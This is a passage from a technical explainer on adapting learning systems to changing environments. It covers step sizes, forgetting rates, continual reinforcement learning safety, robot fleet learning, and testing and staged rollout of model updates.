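If measured times scatter with a standard deviation of 10 seconds and the average drifts by about 1 second per trip, then $r = 100$, $q = 1$ and the best step size is about 0.095. If the average drifts by about 10 seconds per trip, $q$ is 100 and the best step size is about 0.62. Using either one in the wrong conditions roughly doubles the typical error $\sqrt{P}$:

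| Step size | Typical error, slow drift ($q = 1$) | Typical error, fast drift ($q = 100$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 3.2 seconds | 23.6 seconds |
| 0.62 | 6.8 seconds | 12.7 seconds |

Smaller mistakes about the drift do little harm. An operator who assumes $q = 4$ when it is really 1 chooses a step size of 0.18, which raises the error variance by about a quarter.

The *Kalman filter*, the statistically optimal method for this problem, reaches the same step size by tracking the uncertainty of its estimate, $P$. On each trip it uses a step size of $P/(P+r)$, which is large at first, when the estimate is poor, and then settles at the value given by the earlier formula. If nothing drifts, the step size keeps shrinking like $1/n$, which turns the estimate into a plain average. Each of the two step sizes for the closed aisle was therefore right for a different amount of drift.

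The formula needs $q$ and $r$, but a single surprising trip can't show whether drift or noise caused it. The distinction matters because, as *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* points out, more noise calls for a smaller step size and more drift for a larger one. A long record of trips makes it possible to estimate the two separately. The difference between two successive trip times has variance $q + 2r$, which is 201 in the slow-drift example. For trips that are 100 apart, the variance is $100q + 2r$, or 300. Only drift can explain the increase.

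The drift may speed up or slow down, so the "volatile Kalman filter" in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* revises its estimate of $q$ after every observation. Somebody still has to choose a step size for these revisions, which determines how quickly the estimate changes.

### When nothing moves for weeks

A closed road violates the formula's main assumption, because travel times stay constant for weeks and then jump. If a route's average time is constant for 10,000 trips and then rises by 50 seconds, the drift variance averaged over all the trips is $50^2/10{,}000 = 0.25$ per trip. With the same noise as before, the formula then gives a step size of 0.049. This is too large for the weeks before the closure, when a plain average would be more accurate. After the closure it is too small, and the estimate takes 46 trips to cover 90% of the jump.

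A reorganised warehouse violates other assumptions too. Moving the shelves changes many routes at once, but if each route has a separate filter, a measurement on one route doesn't update the estimates for the others. The formula also assumes a measurement at every step, and a robot gets none from an aisle it avoids. A Kalman filter would correctly increase its uncertainty about that aisle over time, but it has no rule for when the robot should go and check.

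For sudden changes, the step size should itself jump and then fall. Psychologists who study how people learn have worked out a rule for this, which *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* writes as

$$\alpha_t = \Omega_t + (1 - \Omega_t)\,\tau_t$$

Here $\Omega_t$ is the probability that a change has just happened, given the latest observation. The relative uncertainty $\tau_t$ acts as the Kalman step size when there has been no change.

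To calculate $\Omega_t$, suppose that trips have averaged 40 seconds with a standard deviation of 10, that there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a change before each trip, and that after a change, any trip time from 0 to 300 seconds is equally likely. A trip of 60 seconds gives a 0.006% probability of change, so the estimate barely moves. A trip of 90 seconds gives 69%, and one of 100 seconds gives 99.8%. After a 90-second trip, the estimate rises to at least 74 seconds, whereas a constant step size of 0.049 would raise it to 42.

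People learn in a similar way. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, 96 people tracked quantities and probabilities that changed suddenly. Their estimates correlated with the best possible ones at 0.96 for quantities and 0.80 for probabilities.

The rule needs a figure for how often changes happen and a good description of ordinary noise. Breakdowns are rare but long, so they don't fit the bell curve in the example. The rule would therefore treat a single 100-second breakdown as a near-certain closure. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* replaces the full calculation with a few simple learners combined, each with its own fixed step size. Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018) later reported an error in that work that affected some of its results, in *Correction*.

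### Step sizes that adjust themselves

Most systems track many quantities, which change at different rates, and nobody knows the drift of each. Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced IDBD, a method that finds a separate step size for each of a model's *weights*, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs to make a prediction. For weight $i$ the update is

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{\beta_i}$$

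where $\delta$ is the latest prediction error, $x_i$ the input and $h_i$ a running record of recent corrections to the weight. If the latest correction points the same way as the recent ones, the weight has been lagging behind and its step size grows. If corrections keep changing direction, the weight has been following noise and its step size shrinks.

Degris and colleagues tested IDBD on a prediction task with 20 inputs. Fifteen of them have no effect on the right answer. The other five have weights of +1 or −1, and every 20 steps one of these weights changes sign. A good learner should stop correcting the weights of the 15 useless inputs and correct the other five quickly. IDBD learned to do this from the errors alone, and it did as well as a learner whose step sizes for the useless inputs were already fixed at zero.

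In a second test, a single quantity drifted at a speed that changed every 50,000 steps, so the best step size moved between 0 and about 0.91. IDBD followed it closely. RMSProp, a common method for training neural networks, reduced the step size when faster drift required a larger one. This happened because it divides each correction by the typical size of recent ones, and faster drift made the errors larger. Adam, a popular extension of RMSProp, divides in the same way and did slightly worse than a single fixed step size on the 20-input task.

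IDBD requires choosing one number, $\theta$, instead of many step sizes. This number sets how fast the step sizes change, and it can be hard to choose. When Degris and colleagues varied the size of the five changing weights from 0.1 to 10, the best $\theta$ shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best fixed step size stayed the same. Gazi and colleagues regard such sensitivity as a general problem in continual learning. They doubt that a single algorithm will do well in every environment, and call for methods that at least get worse gradually when their assumptions are wrong.

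### Choosing what to forget

The simplest way to forget old data is to average over a sliding window. A window of 20 trips suppresses noise about as well as a constant step size of 0.095. Twenty trips after a sudden change, the window contains only trips made since the change, whereas the estimate with the constant step size still has about 14% of the error the change caused.

A window forgets everything at the same age, which is wasteful if some knowledge lasts longer than the rest. Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, let each weight fade towards zero at its own rate $\lambda_i$:

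$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\lambda_i)\,w_i + \alpha\,\delta\,x_i$$

If a weight decays at rate $\lambda_i$, information stays in it for roughly $1/\lambda_i$ steps. FADE tracks how a slightly different rate would have altered each weight, then changes the rate in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. It was tested on the same kind of 20-input task, where it can be combined with IDBD.

| Step size | Forgetting rate | Mean squared error |
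|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 3.63 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 2.73 |
| Fixed | Learned (FADE) | 1.65 |
| Learned (IDBD) | None | 1.49 |
| Learned (IDBD) | Fixed | 1.30 |
| Learned (IDBD) | Learned (FADE) | 1.25 |

FADE set a forgetting rate of about 0.9 for the useless inputs, which gives a memory of about one step, and about 0.02 for the useful ones, which gives a memory of about 50 steps. Learning both the step size and the forgetting rate worked best, because the step size controls how fast new information comes in and the forgetting rate controls how long old information stays. But when the step sizes were learned, a well-chosen fixed forgetting rate worked nearly as well.

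A test on images of handwritten characters gave a similar result. Ramesh and colleagues shuffled the labels every 2,500 images, so the same shape then counted as a different character. FADE was right 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the best earlier method. A fixed forgetting rate applied only to the network's last layer, which links shapes to labels, reached 80%, so most of the gain came from choosing where to apply forgetting.

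Learning the rate is more useful when the initial rate is bad. In a task where a network had to imitate another network that kept changing, the worst fixed rate gave an error of 0.0360 and the best gave 0.0099. When FADE started from the worst rate, it reduced the error to 0.0125.

Störck and colleagues apply forgetting to an agent that acts. Their method, value decay, lets the values of untried options fade towards a baseline. They studied it in a simulation where a car with a weakening engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. An ordinary deep Q-network came to enormously overestimate the values near the top. With value decay, the values of states just outside the car's usual path stayed near the baseline. As the old swing stopped reaching the top, these states began to look better by comparison, so the car tried longer swings and nearly always succeeded.

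Value decay had the best average rank across the six changing environments, but its lead was not statistically significant. PPO, an established method that learns only from fresh experience and so does not train on outdated records, earned the most reward in three of the six but failed to learn at all in another. Value decay also requires the developer to generate realistic states whose values can be decayed, which is easy for a robot arm's joint angles but hard for camera images.

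### Fast and slow learners together

Instead of looking for one right speed, a system can learn at several speeds at once. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, published in May 2026, does this with a chain of copies of the same network parameters. The first copy learns from experience in the usual way. Each later copy $u_k$ moves slowly towards its neighbours:

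$$u_k \leftarrow u_k + \eta_k\left[\,g_{k-1}(u_{k-1}-u_k) + g_k(u_{k+1}-u_k)\,\right]$$

The effect resembles a row of water tanks joined by pipes, where each tank is wider than the one before and each pipe narrower. A short disturbance raises the level in the first tank, but the extra water soon drains away. A lasting change gradually fills the other tanks, which then bring the first one back towards their level after later disturbances.

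The researchers tested the chain on simulated walking bodies whose mass changed smoothly and on an agent in slippery rooms, where it sometimes made a different move from the one it chose. Agents with the chain did better than agents that periodically reset part of their network to make it learn faster. Six or nine copies worked better than three, though an agent that could draw directly on all the slower copies relied most on the faster ones among them. Much larger networks without the chain did not perform as well as agents with it.

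The chain worked best when it held *successor features* (predictions of what the agent will encounter if it follows its policy) rather than estimates of reward. It helped much less when the changes in mass were mild.

These results favour slow learning, but the mass in the main tests rose and fell in a noisy wave, so earlier conditions kept coming back and memories of them stayed useful. The chain also helped with two less regular kinds of drift, but the researchers didn't test a one-off, permanent change. If an operator moves the shelves for good, the slow copies could slow the policy's adjustment to the new layout. The method also rules out Adam and similar optimisers, because they rescale corrections and so disrupt the copies' different learning speeds.

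### Matching the pace of the world

The world keeps changing while a system trains. In *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023) distinguish the *environment tempo*, how fast the world changes, from the *agent tempo*, how often the agent updates its policy. Their example is a robot that has to reach a moving box. Suppose each training update takes one second. In ten seconds the robot can observe the box ten times and train for one second after each observation, or observe it four times and train for three seconds in between. The first plan gives it a good idea of where the box is going but too little training to move there well. The second gives it a better-trained policy, but it predicts the box's position poorly and goes to the wrong place.

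ProST forecasts the environment at the next interaction and trains the policy for that forecast. It chooses the training time that minimises the sum of two bounds on regret. With longer training, one bound rises because the forecast gets worse, and the other falls because the policy gets better. If the environment doesn't change, the best plan is to train for the whole period. The faster it changes, the shorter the window of past data the forecast should use. The window shrinks with the two-thirds power of the amount of change, as the restart interval for bandits does, so eight times as much change cuts it to a quarter.

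In simulation, the second-longest of five training times worked best, as the theory suggests. ProST earned more reward than all four rival methods in 14 of 21 comparisons across three simulated bodies. But it assumes that the agent can measure, at least roughly, whatever is driving the change. The agent can do this when a box drifts, but when a road closes overnight it has no earlier trend to extrapolate.

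### How long real adaptation takes

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) measured how long robots take to recover from a change they are not told about. Their robots use DreamerV3, in which an agent learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of its actions. The agent then practises largely on experience simulated by this model.

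The program also uses the world model to decide when to start learning. During normal operation, the model predicts the next 15 steps, and the program compares these predictions with the robot's actual observations and rewards. If the average error for either moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, training begins. The program discards experience from before the change, which may weaken old skills, and stops training when the errors and several internal measures have levelled off.

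| Robot | Change | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking figure | Gear ratio of one joint halved | Under 10,000 steps (2 minutes) for most measures |
| Simulated four-legged robot | One hind leg limited to a third of its speed | About 5,000 steps (4 minutes) to walk steadily |
| Model car, one tenth of full size | Moved from simulation to the real car | About 10,000 steps (8 minutes) to drive steadily, 40,000 (33 minutes) to match the simulated reward |
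| The same car | Socks on the rear wheels, which reduced their grip | About 10,000 steps (8 minutes) |

Domberg and Schildbach conclude that larger changes take proportionally longer to learn. The two car experiments fit this but don't prove it, because the figures of 10,000 and 40,000 steps partly reflect different standards for when learning was finished. The car was driving steadily about 10,000 steps after it left the simulation, and it spent most of the remaining time getting faster and smoother. Recovery isn't certain. In one run the four-legged robot never settled, and the program eventually ended the attempt.

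The socks also exposed a weakness in the trigger. They cut the car's reward by about 20%, but the average prediction error hardly rose, because averaging over all the measurements hid a clear peak in the error for how fast the car was turning. Tracking each measurement separately would make the trigger more sensitive, but it would also cause more false alarms. These are already a risk with a limit of three standard deviations. The car takes 20 readings a second, so if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, one would cross the limit by chance about every 19 seconds.

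Eight minutes is a quick recovery for a model car on a laboratory track, but a full-size car at 65 miles an hour would cover about 9 miles in that time. Before it adapted, the model car drove jerkily, kept getting too close to the walls and crashed. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a reinforcement learner has to make a mistake several times before learning to avoid it, which usually rules out this kind of learning where mistakes are dangerous.

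### When the world changes too fast

Little research has dealt with the safety of agents that keep learning, according to *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026). In July 2026, Tomashevskiy proposed in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that an agent should estimate whether it can adapt in time and act more cautiously when it can't.

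The agent condenses its recent experience into a list of numbers describing current conditions, such as how dense and aggressive the traffic is, and forecasts what the list will be a short time ahead. The distance $A$ between the present and forecast lists is the *adaptation demand*. The developer sets the *adaptation capacity* $C$ from training records. They collect the shifts after which the agent got its rate of safety violations back down within a set time, and pick a cautious value from the range of those shifts' sizes. If $A/C$ is above 1, the forecast change is bigger than the agent can safely absorb.

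The agent doesn't respond by learning faster. Instead, it lowers the highest predicted risk that it accepts in an action:

$$\text{risk limit} = \tau_0 - c\,\max\left(0,\; \frac{A}{C} - 1\right)$$

where $\tau_0$ is the normal limit and $c$ sets how strongly the agent reacts. Suppose the normal limit is 0.30 and $c$ is 0.2. If demand is one and a half times capacity, the limit drops to 0.20. An action with a predicted risk of 0.25, which the agent would normally take, is now off limits. A *shield*, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, replaces it with the least risky permitted action, or with a cautious fallback if no action qualifies. The agent can also subtract a penalty from the reward for risky actions during such periods, so that its policy learns to avoid them.

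Tomashevskiy tested both responses in a simulation of a car merging onto a highway, where the traffic switched at random between several patterns. A violation is a step with a collision or too little distance from another vehicle. The table gives the share of steps with a violation, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000-step stretch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch |
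|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The shield clearly reduced violations, but the experiment is weak evidence that comparing demand with capacity caused the reduction. The traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after one switch contained about 500 others. The unprotected car did no worse in that period than later, which suggests that the test didn't isolate the dangerous moments after a change. Tomashevskiy also didn't compare the method with a shield that always used a strict limit, which might have prevented as many violations. Since the results don't include a full account of how well the cars drove, some of the added safety could have come from the cars merging less often.

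The capacity figure is also incomplete, because it includes only shifts that the agent recovered from. A size of shift that the agent recovered from half the time can therefore still count as safe. A developer would need to include the failures before relying on the figure.

For closed roads, forecasting is the harder problem. Traffic often thickens gradually, so a car could slow down before conditions exceed what it can handle. When a crew puts out cones overnight, the car gets almost no warning until its sensors detect them. It then has a few seconds to respond, but even the model car needed minutes to learn. It has to rely on a response its developers prepared and tested beforehand, such as slowing down and staying out of the lane.

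## Making the update and checking it

A prepared response, such as slowing down, gives the operator time to repair the system. The possible repairs differ in how soon they take effect and how much of the system they change.

| Repair | Time to effect | Main cost | What it can repair | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict where or when the system operates | Minutes | Lost service | Any fault, if the operator knows where it occurs | The hazard turns up in a place nobody listed |
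| Correct a map or database | Minutes to hours | Collecting and checking facts | Facts stored outside the trained weights | The correction is late or wrong, or the policy ignores it |
| Change what the model reads in its context or memory | The next decision | Longer inputs and upkeep of the notes | Choices among things the model can already do | Old notes outweigh new ones |
| Fine-tune the weights | Hours to days | New data, computing and testing | Perception, skills and priorities | The model loses old skills or safe habits |
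| Retrain from the start | Days to months | All the data, computing and testing again | Almost anything the new training data covers | New faults appear, and rare old cases may be missing |

An operator can make a quick repair to limit the harm, then work on a slower one. Restricting the operating scope doesn't improve the policy, and Waymo's restrictions of April 2026 didn't keep its cars out of closed lanes in May. The operator should use the diagnosis to decide how far down the table to go, since retraining a picking arm because somebody moved the shelves would add risk for no benefit.

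### Adapting with frozen weights

In *in-context reinforcement learning*, which Run and Ding survey, a model with frozen weights reads a record of what it has tried and what happened, and chooses better actions as a result. They write its policy as

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation, $C_t$ is the context, and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. A new note takes effect at the next decision, and the operator can undo the change by deleting the note.

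This works only for tasks the frozen model can already do. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no training on the tasks, controlled simulated robots by looking at the results of its actions and adjusting. It succeeded in an average of 22.5% of attempts across 42 tasks, compared with 19.3% for the best specially trained robot policy tested. Feedback in the context can therefore be as effective as special training, although the model still failed in more than three quarters of its attempts.

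After a change, the record itself can be misleading. Run and Ding measure the value of one item $c$ in the context by how much it improves the expected return:

$$\nu_t(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_t(s_t, a_t \mid C_t) - Q_t(s_t, a_t \mid C_t \setminus \{c\})\,\right]$$

The first term is the return when the model reads the whole context, and the second is the return when it reads everything except $c$. In the warehouse example, aisle A takes 40 seconds when open and 90 when blocked, and aisle B takes 60. If the note "A is faster" makes the robot choose A instead of B, it saves 20 seconds per trip while A is open and adds 30 seconds per trip while A is blocked. When A reopens, the note saves 20 seconds again, so its age alone doesn't determine whether it helps.

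Run and Ding describe several ways a model can misuse such a record. In *stale imitation*, it copies a run that earned a high reward under the old conditions. In *context inertia*, a thousand old successes outweigh three new failures, so the model observes the new rewards but changes its behaviour late. A search through stored experience can return cases that look like the present one but come from before the change. A summary may leave out the one event that revealed the change. Deleting old material aggressively avoids some of these problems, but the agent then has to relearn everything when the old conditions return.

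A longer context can therefore help or hurt. To find out which, a developer can test the same model after the same change with its full history, with recent history only, and with only the history since the change. If the model does much better with the last of these, it has the necessary skill and old evidence is interfering, so the developer should fix the memory and leave the weights unchanged.

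One way to build such a model is to train it on the complete histories of other learning programs, so that it picks up how they improved. If conditions never changed in those histories, the model may learn to always trust whatever once worked. Run and Ding suggest including histories in which old evidence becomes wrong. In their survey, they mostly analyse what can go wrong, and they point out that many tests in the field give a model new tasks but never change a task partway through.

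### A robot with outdated memories

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how a robot agent copes when its memories predate a rule change. The robot's physical skills are frozen, and it learns only which actions people at its site find acceptable. Suppose it puts a glass of water beside a laptop near the edge of a table, and somebody objects, "Not there." The rule could be to keep drinks away from the laptop or away from the edge. The robot may apply the correction too narrowly and repeat the mistake when the laptop moves, or too broadly and rule out good places for the glass.

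Their method, the *scope ladder*, gives priority to memory in familiar situations. If the robot has had a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it relies on the three most similar records. Otherwise it combines memory with about 1,800 possible rules and a simple statistical learner, giving more weight to whichever has best predicted past verdicts. Zhang and colleagues compared a robot using this method with one that used memory alone. A robot earned 1 point for each acceptable action, lost 1 for each unacceptable one, and scored 0 for doing nothing.

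At 150 simulated sites, the ladder did better than memory alone while the rule stayed the same, averaging 0.650 points per job against 0.597 where most scenes repeated. When the rule changed without announcement halfway through, memory alone did better, averaging 0.317 against the ladder's 0.298. The ladder relies on its old records in familiar scenes, where two old approvals can outvote one new rejection.

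The size of the reversal is less certain than its cause. In a separate study at other sites, the ladder stayed slightly ahead after the change, scoring 0.372 against the other method's 0.351. It is clearer that neither method recovered well, since a robot that knew the new rule would have scored about 0.89 in that study.

Zhang and colleagues also tried deleting stale memories. When somebody rejects an action, the robot deletes its earlier approvals of that action in scenes with the same recognised objects and positions. This raised the score after a change from 0.351 to 0.378, which closed about 5% of the gap to a robot that knew the rule. The robot never deleted any approvals while the rule was fixed, so the method did no harm then. It probably helped so little because the robot has to make a mistake in a situation before it deletes any memories of that situation, and because the ladder's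 general rules can be out of date as well.

Two smaller tests compared the ladder with language-model agents that can edit their own notes. A simulated robot pushed objects on a tabletop. The table below shows the results for the jobs after a rule change.

| Comparison | Jobs accepted, ladder | Jobs accepted, language-model agent | Wrong actions, ladder | Wrong actions, language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
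| Agent with examples and editable notes | 21 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Agent adapted from the CarryOn system | 17 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 9 | 5 |

Being able to rewrite a note may explain why there were fewer wrong actions, but each row covers only three sequences of jobs with a rule change, so chance could explain much of the difference. The language-model agents also asked more questions and sometimes missed the 60-second limit for a decision. Over all jobs, including those without a rule change, the ladder completed slightly more than either agent. Zhang and colleagues regard reliable adaptation to unannounced changes as an unsolved problem.

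The remedy is much simpler when the operator knows that a rule has changed. Each memory should include when and under what conditions the robot recorded it. The operator can then set aside memories from before the change and restore them if the old rule returns.

### What changing the weights can destroy

If a picking arm's vision network has never learned to recognise transparent bottles, adding notes won't fix that, and the network's weights have to change. One hazard is that training on a new task can ruin performance on an old one, because a neural network uses the same weights for many skills. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

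The simplest protection is to keep training on old examples along with the new ones, as Google did with its robot arm. Another is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most for an earlier task. It adds a penalty to $L_{\text{new}}$, the ordinary training loss on the new task:

$$\text{total loss} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

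Here $w_i$ is the current value of a weight, $w_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value after the old task, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on it. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if $F_i = 100$, but only 0.005 if $F_i = 1$. Training can therefore change the weights that the old task hardly needed with little penalty. After many tasks, few such weights may remain, making it harder for the network to learn new ones.

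The other hazard is *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard networks, trained on a long series of tasks, could end up learning no better than a shallow network. Continually resetting a small share of the network's least-used units to random values could prevent this.

Large language models can also become worse at learning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes models of 5 million to 314 million parameters that learned from text in a sequence of languages. The researchers regularly tested how well each model could still learn Vietnamese, which they had left out of that sequence. Models of every size eventually got worse at learning it. The decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. The same decline appeared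 when the mixture of languages stayed constant, so it doesn't require a changing world. Today's leading models are far larger, and the trend may not hold at their size.

Tests on old tasks reveal forgetting, but a network can pass all of them and still have become slow to learn new tasks. A developer can detect this slowdown by recording how much data and training each update needs to reach the same standard. If the amount keeps rising, it may be better to start the next update from an early copy of the model, or to retrain from scratch.

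### Safety limits and old skills

An update can also make a system forget how to behave safely. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* tests this with three simulated robots. A two-legged "cheetah" has to run without exceeding a speed limit while it repeatedly loses a leg and gets it back. A four-legged "ant" has a similar task and loses two legs at a time. A robot arm has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, without tipping over a mug of coffee in its way.

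The researchers compared eight methods, all of which learned during the task and had information about when conditions changed. The baseline was PPO, an established method. Three methods added safety limits (CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID), and two added protection against forgetting (PPO with EWC, and replay of old experience). The researchers' own two methods were meant to do both. Safe EWC uses the EWC penalty and subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged and gives less protection to weights linked to unsafe behaviour.

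The table shows six of them. "Forgetting" is the drop in performance when an earlier task returns, as a share of the original gain from training on that task. The safety cost measures speeding for the cheetah and mug tilt for the arm.

| Method | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: safety cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
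| CPO | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| CF-EWC | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |
| Safe EWC | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

On the arm, no method combined safety, success and low forgetting. CPO learned the tasks but forgot much of them. It also began to knock the mug over more often both times the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. Safe EWC avoided these spikes but succeeded in only 14% of attempts. Its low forgetting score is less impressive than it looks, because it had learned little that it could forget. It lost 450 points for every step the mug lay flat, so it may have learned mainly to keep away from the mug.

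The conflict was weaker elsewhere. On the cheetah, Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost and one of the lowest forgetting scores, but ran somewhat slower than PPO. The arm's costs also varied so much across each method's five runs that small differences between methods mean little. But the spikes in CPO's safety cost suggest that when a deployed robot is fine-tuned, good results on the new task can hide the loss of a safe habit. A developer can enforce a simple limit, such as a maximum speed, in a separate program that fine-tuning can't erase. Protecting a mug is harder, because the program would have to recognise the mug and predict where the arm will go.

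### A fleet that learns together

A fleet of robots can gather new experience faster than a single robot by pooling it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning while Deploying* with 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot. One shared policy had to handle eight tasks. Four were restocking jobs in a mock grocery store. The other four were making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes, each of which takes three to five minutes.

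The policy first learned from human demonstrations and then from a stored collection of successes, failures and deliberate exploration of difficult situations. The robots then worked for four hours, collecting about 60 robot-hours of experience and sending data from every attempt to a central computer. The computer trained the policy on a mixture of old and new data and sent the fleet an updated version every 50 training steps. This stage changed only the part of the policy that generates movements. The part that processes images and language stayed frozen, which helps to preserve what it had already learned.

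| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger (imitation with human corrections) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP (rounds of learning from recorded attempts) | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning while Deploying, before the four hours | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning while Deploying, after the four hours | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

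The four hours helped most on the long tasks. Scores on these tasks are averages over the steps, with half a point for a step that needed a second try, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean 91% of the drinks turned out right. If all the lost points came from independent failures, a robot with that score would complete six steps without a failure only about 57% of the time.

People could take over when a robot got into trouble. The system stored their actions in the same form as the robot's own and rewarded them in the same way, by whether the attempt eventually succeeded. It could therefore learn from failures and half-finished attempts as well as from corrections. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the company's own account of the project, contrasts this with systems that keep only good examples to imitate. HG-DAgger, which relies on imitation, did slightly worse at making tea than the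 policy it started from, and Wang and colleagues suggest that inconsistent human corrections were the cause. Their main comparison doesn't show how well the fleet would have learned without corrections.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) comes closer to answering that, with up to 96 of AgiBot's newer robots. People provided corrections only at the start, and after that they reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. After a failed attempt, the program takes up to three seconds of recordings from shortly before the end, finds the most similar moments in successful attempts, and trains more heavily on what the robots did there, without ever imitating the failed actions.

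Average success on five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3% in tests on two robots that had supplied no training data. Human corrections had produced a larger gain in the earlier stage, from 36.3% to 81.0%. A fleet can therefore improve a fairly good policy without further corrections, but this result doesn't show that it could do without them from the beginning.

The update worked better with larger fleets. For packing a phone and its accessories into a box, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots, but only to 86.7% with 16. With eight, the updated policy did worse than the one it replaced, both on this task and on assembling a stool. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets had both more data and more variety, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

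Both projects kept the tasks the same while the robots learned, so they measured how a fleet improves with practice, not how it recovers from a sudden change. Their results do suggest that a warehouse with dozens of identical arms could collect enough experience within hours of a packaging change, if it can reliably tell success from failure. Wang and colleagues point out that their method includes no explicit model of safety. When a fleet receives a new policy every few minutes, a bad update can spread through it within minutes.

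### Testing before release

The eight-robot result shows why an operator has to test an update even when it comes from fresh, relevant data. The first cases to test are the failures that prompted the update. The operator saves the sensor records, maps and software version from each failure, then runs the new version on the saved records and maps. A recording is enough to test whether the software now recognises a row of cones. But once the new policy acts differently from the old one, the recorded images no longer match what the car would encounter, and the rest of the test needs a simulator or a closed track.

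A system can pass these replays by learning those particular cases, so the developer should also test variations of the change. For a closed lane, the tests could vary the spacing of the cones, the light, the speed and the angle of the road, and leave out the warning sign. They should also include cases that call for no response, such as cones stacked on the shoulder of an open road. Otherwise a car that stops for every cone would get a perfect score. Where possible, somebody who didn't work on the update should choose some of the variations.

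Tests under the old conditions check for forgetting. The picking arm should still handle cardboard boxes after it has learned about plastic ones. The developer should score safety separately, since the robot arm with the coffee mug could lose safe habits while still completing tasks. For systems with a memory, Run and Ding recommend at least one test in which the agent must discard old experience and another in which it must recover it. An agent that relies only on recent events would pass the first and fail the second. They also propose measuring *recovery time*, which is how long after a change the agent's average performance takes to reach a chosen share, say 90%, of the best possible.

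The next step is a trial in real use. A warehouse can use *switchback trials*, which Lyft relied on before it released its matching algorithm worldwide, as Behdin and colleagues note. The whole site, rather than half of the robots, switches between the old and new versions in random order, for example every few hours. The operator ignores data from the first minutes after each switch, when robots are still where the other version left them. Such a trial can reveal a 5% change in throughput within days or weeks, but it cannot detect changes in the rate of accidents that happen once a year.

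A *staged release* limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots makes 100,000 trips a day, and an update has a fault that appears once in 500 trips. If only 10 robots receive the update, they will have about two failures in their 1,000 daily trips, whereas the full fleet would have about 200 a day. The fault has an 86% chance of appearing on the first day. A fault that appears once in 50,000 trips has only a 2% chance of appearing that day, so the operator would probably miss it unless this stage lasted for weeks. The first group should also work where the change happened, because trips in an unchanged part of the building reveal little about the new aisles.

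The operator should decide in advance which results will stop the release, and keep the old version ready for a *rollback*. If the new version has written notes to a shared memory or altered a map, the operator will need to restore that memory or map as well as the old weights. The old version is still out of date, so a rollback may bring back the original failures. A rollback is safest if the operator also reinstates the operating restrictions that were in force before the update.

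### How many encounters without a failure

Even a clean record supports only a limited claim. If a system fails with probability $p$ each time it encounters a certain hazard, and the encounters are independent, the probability of $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim that the failure rate is below $p$ with 95% confidence, $n$ has to be large enough that a system with a failure rate of $p$ would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

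$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

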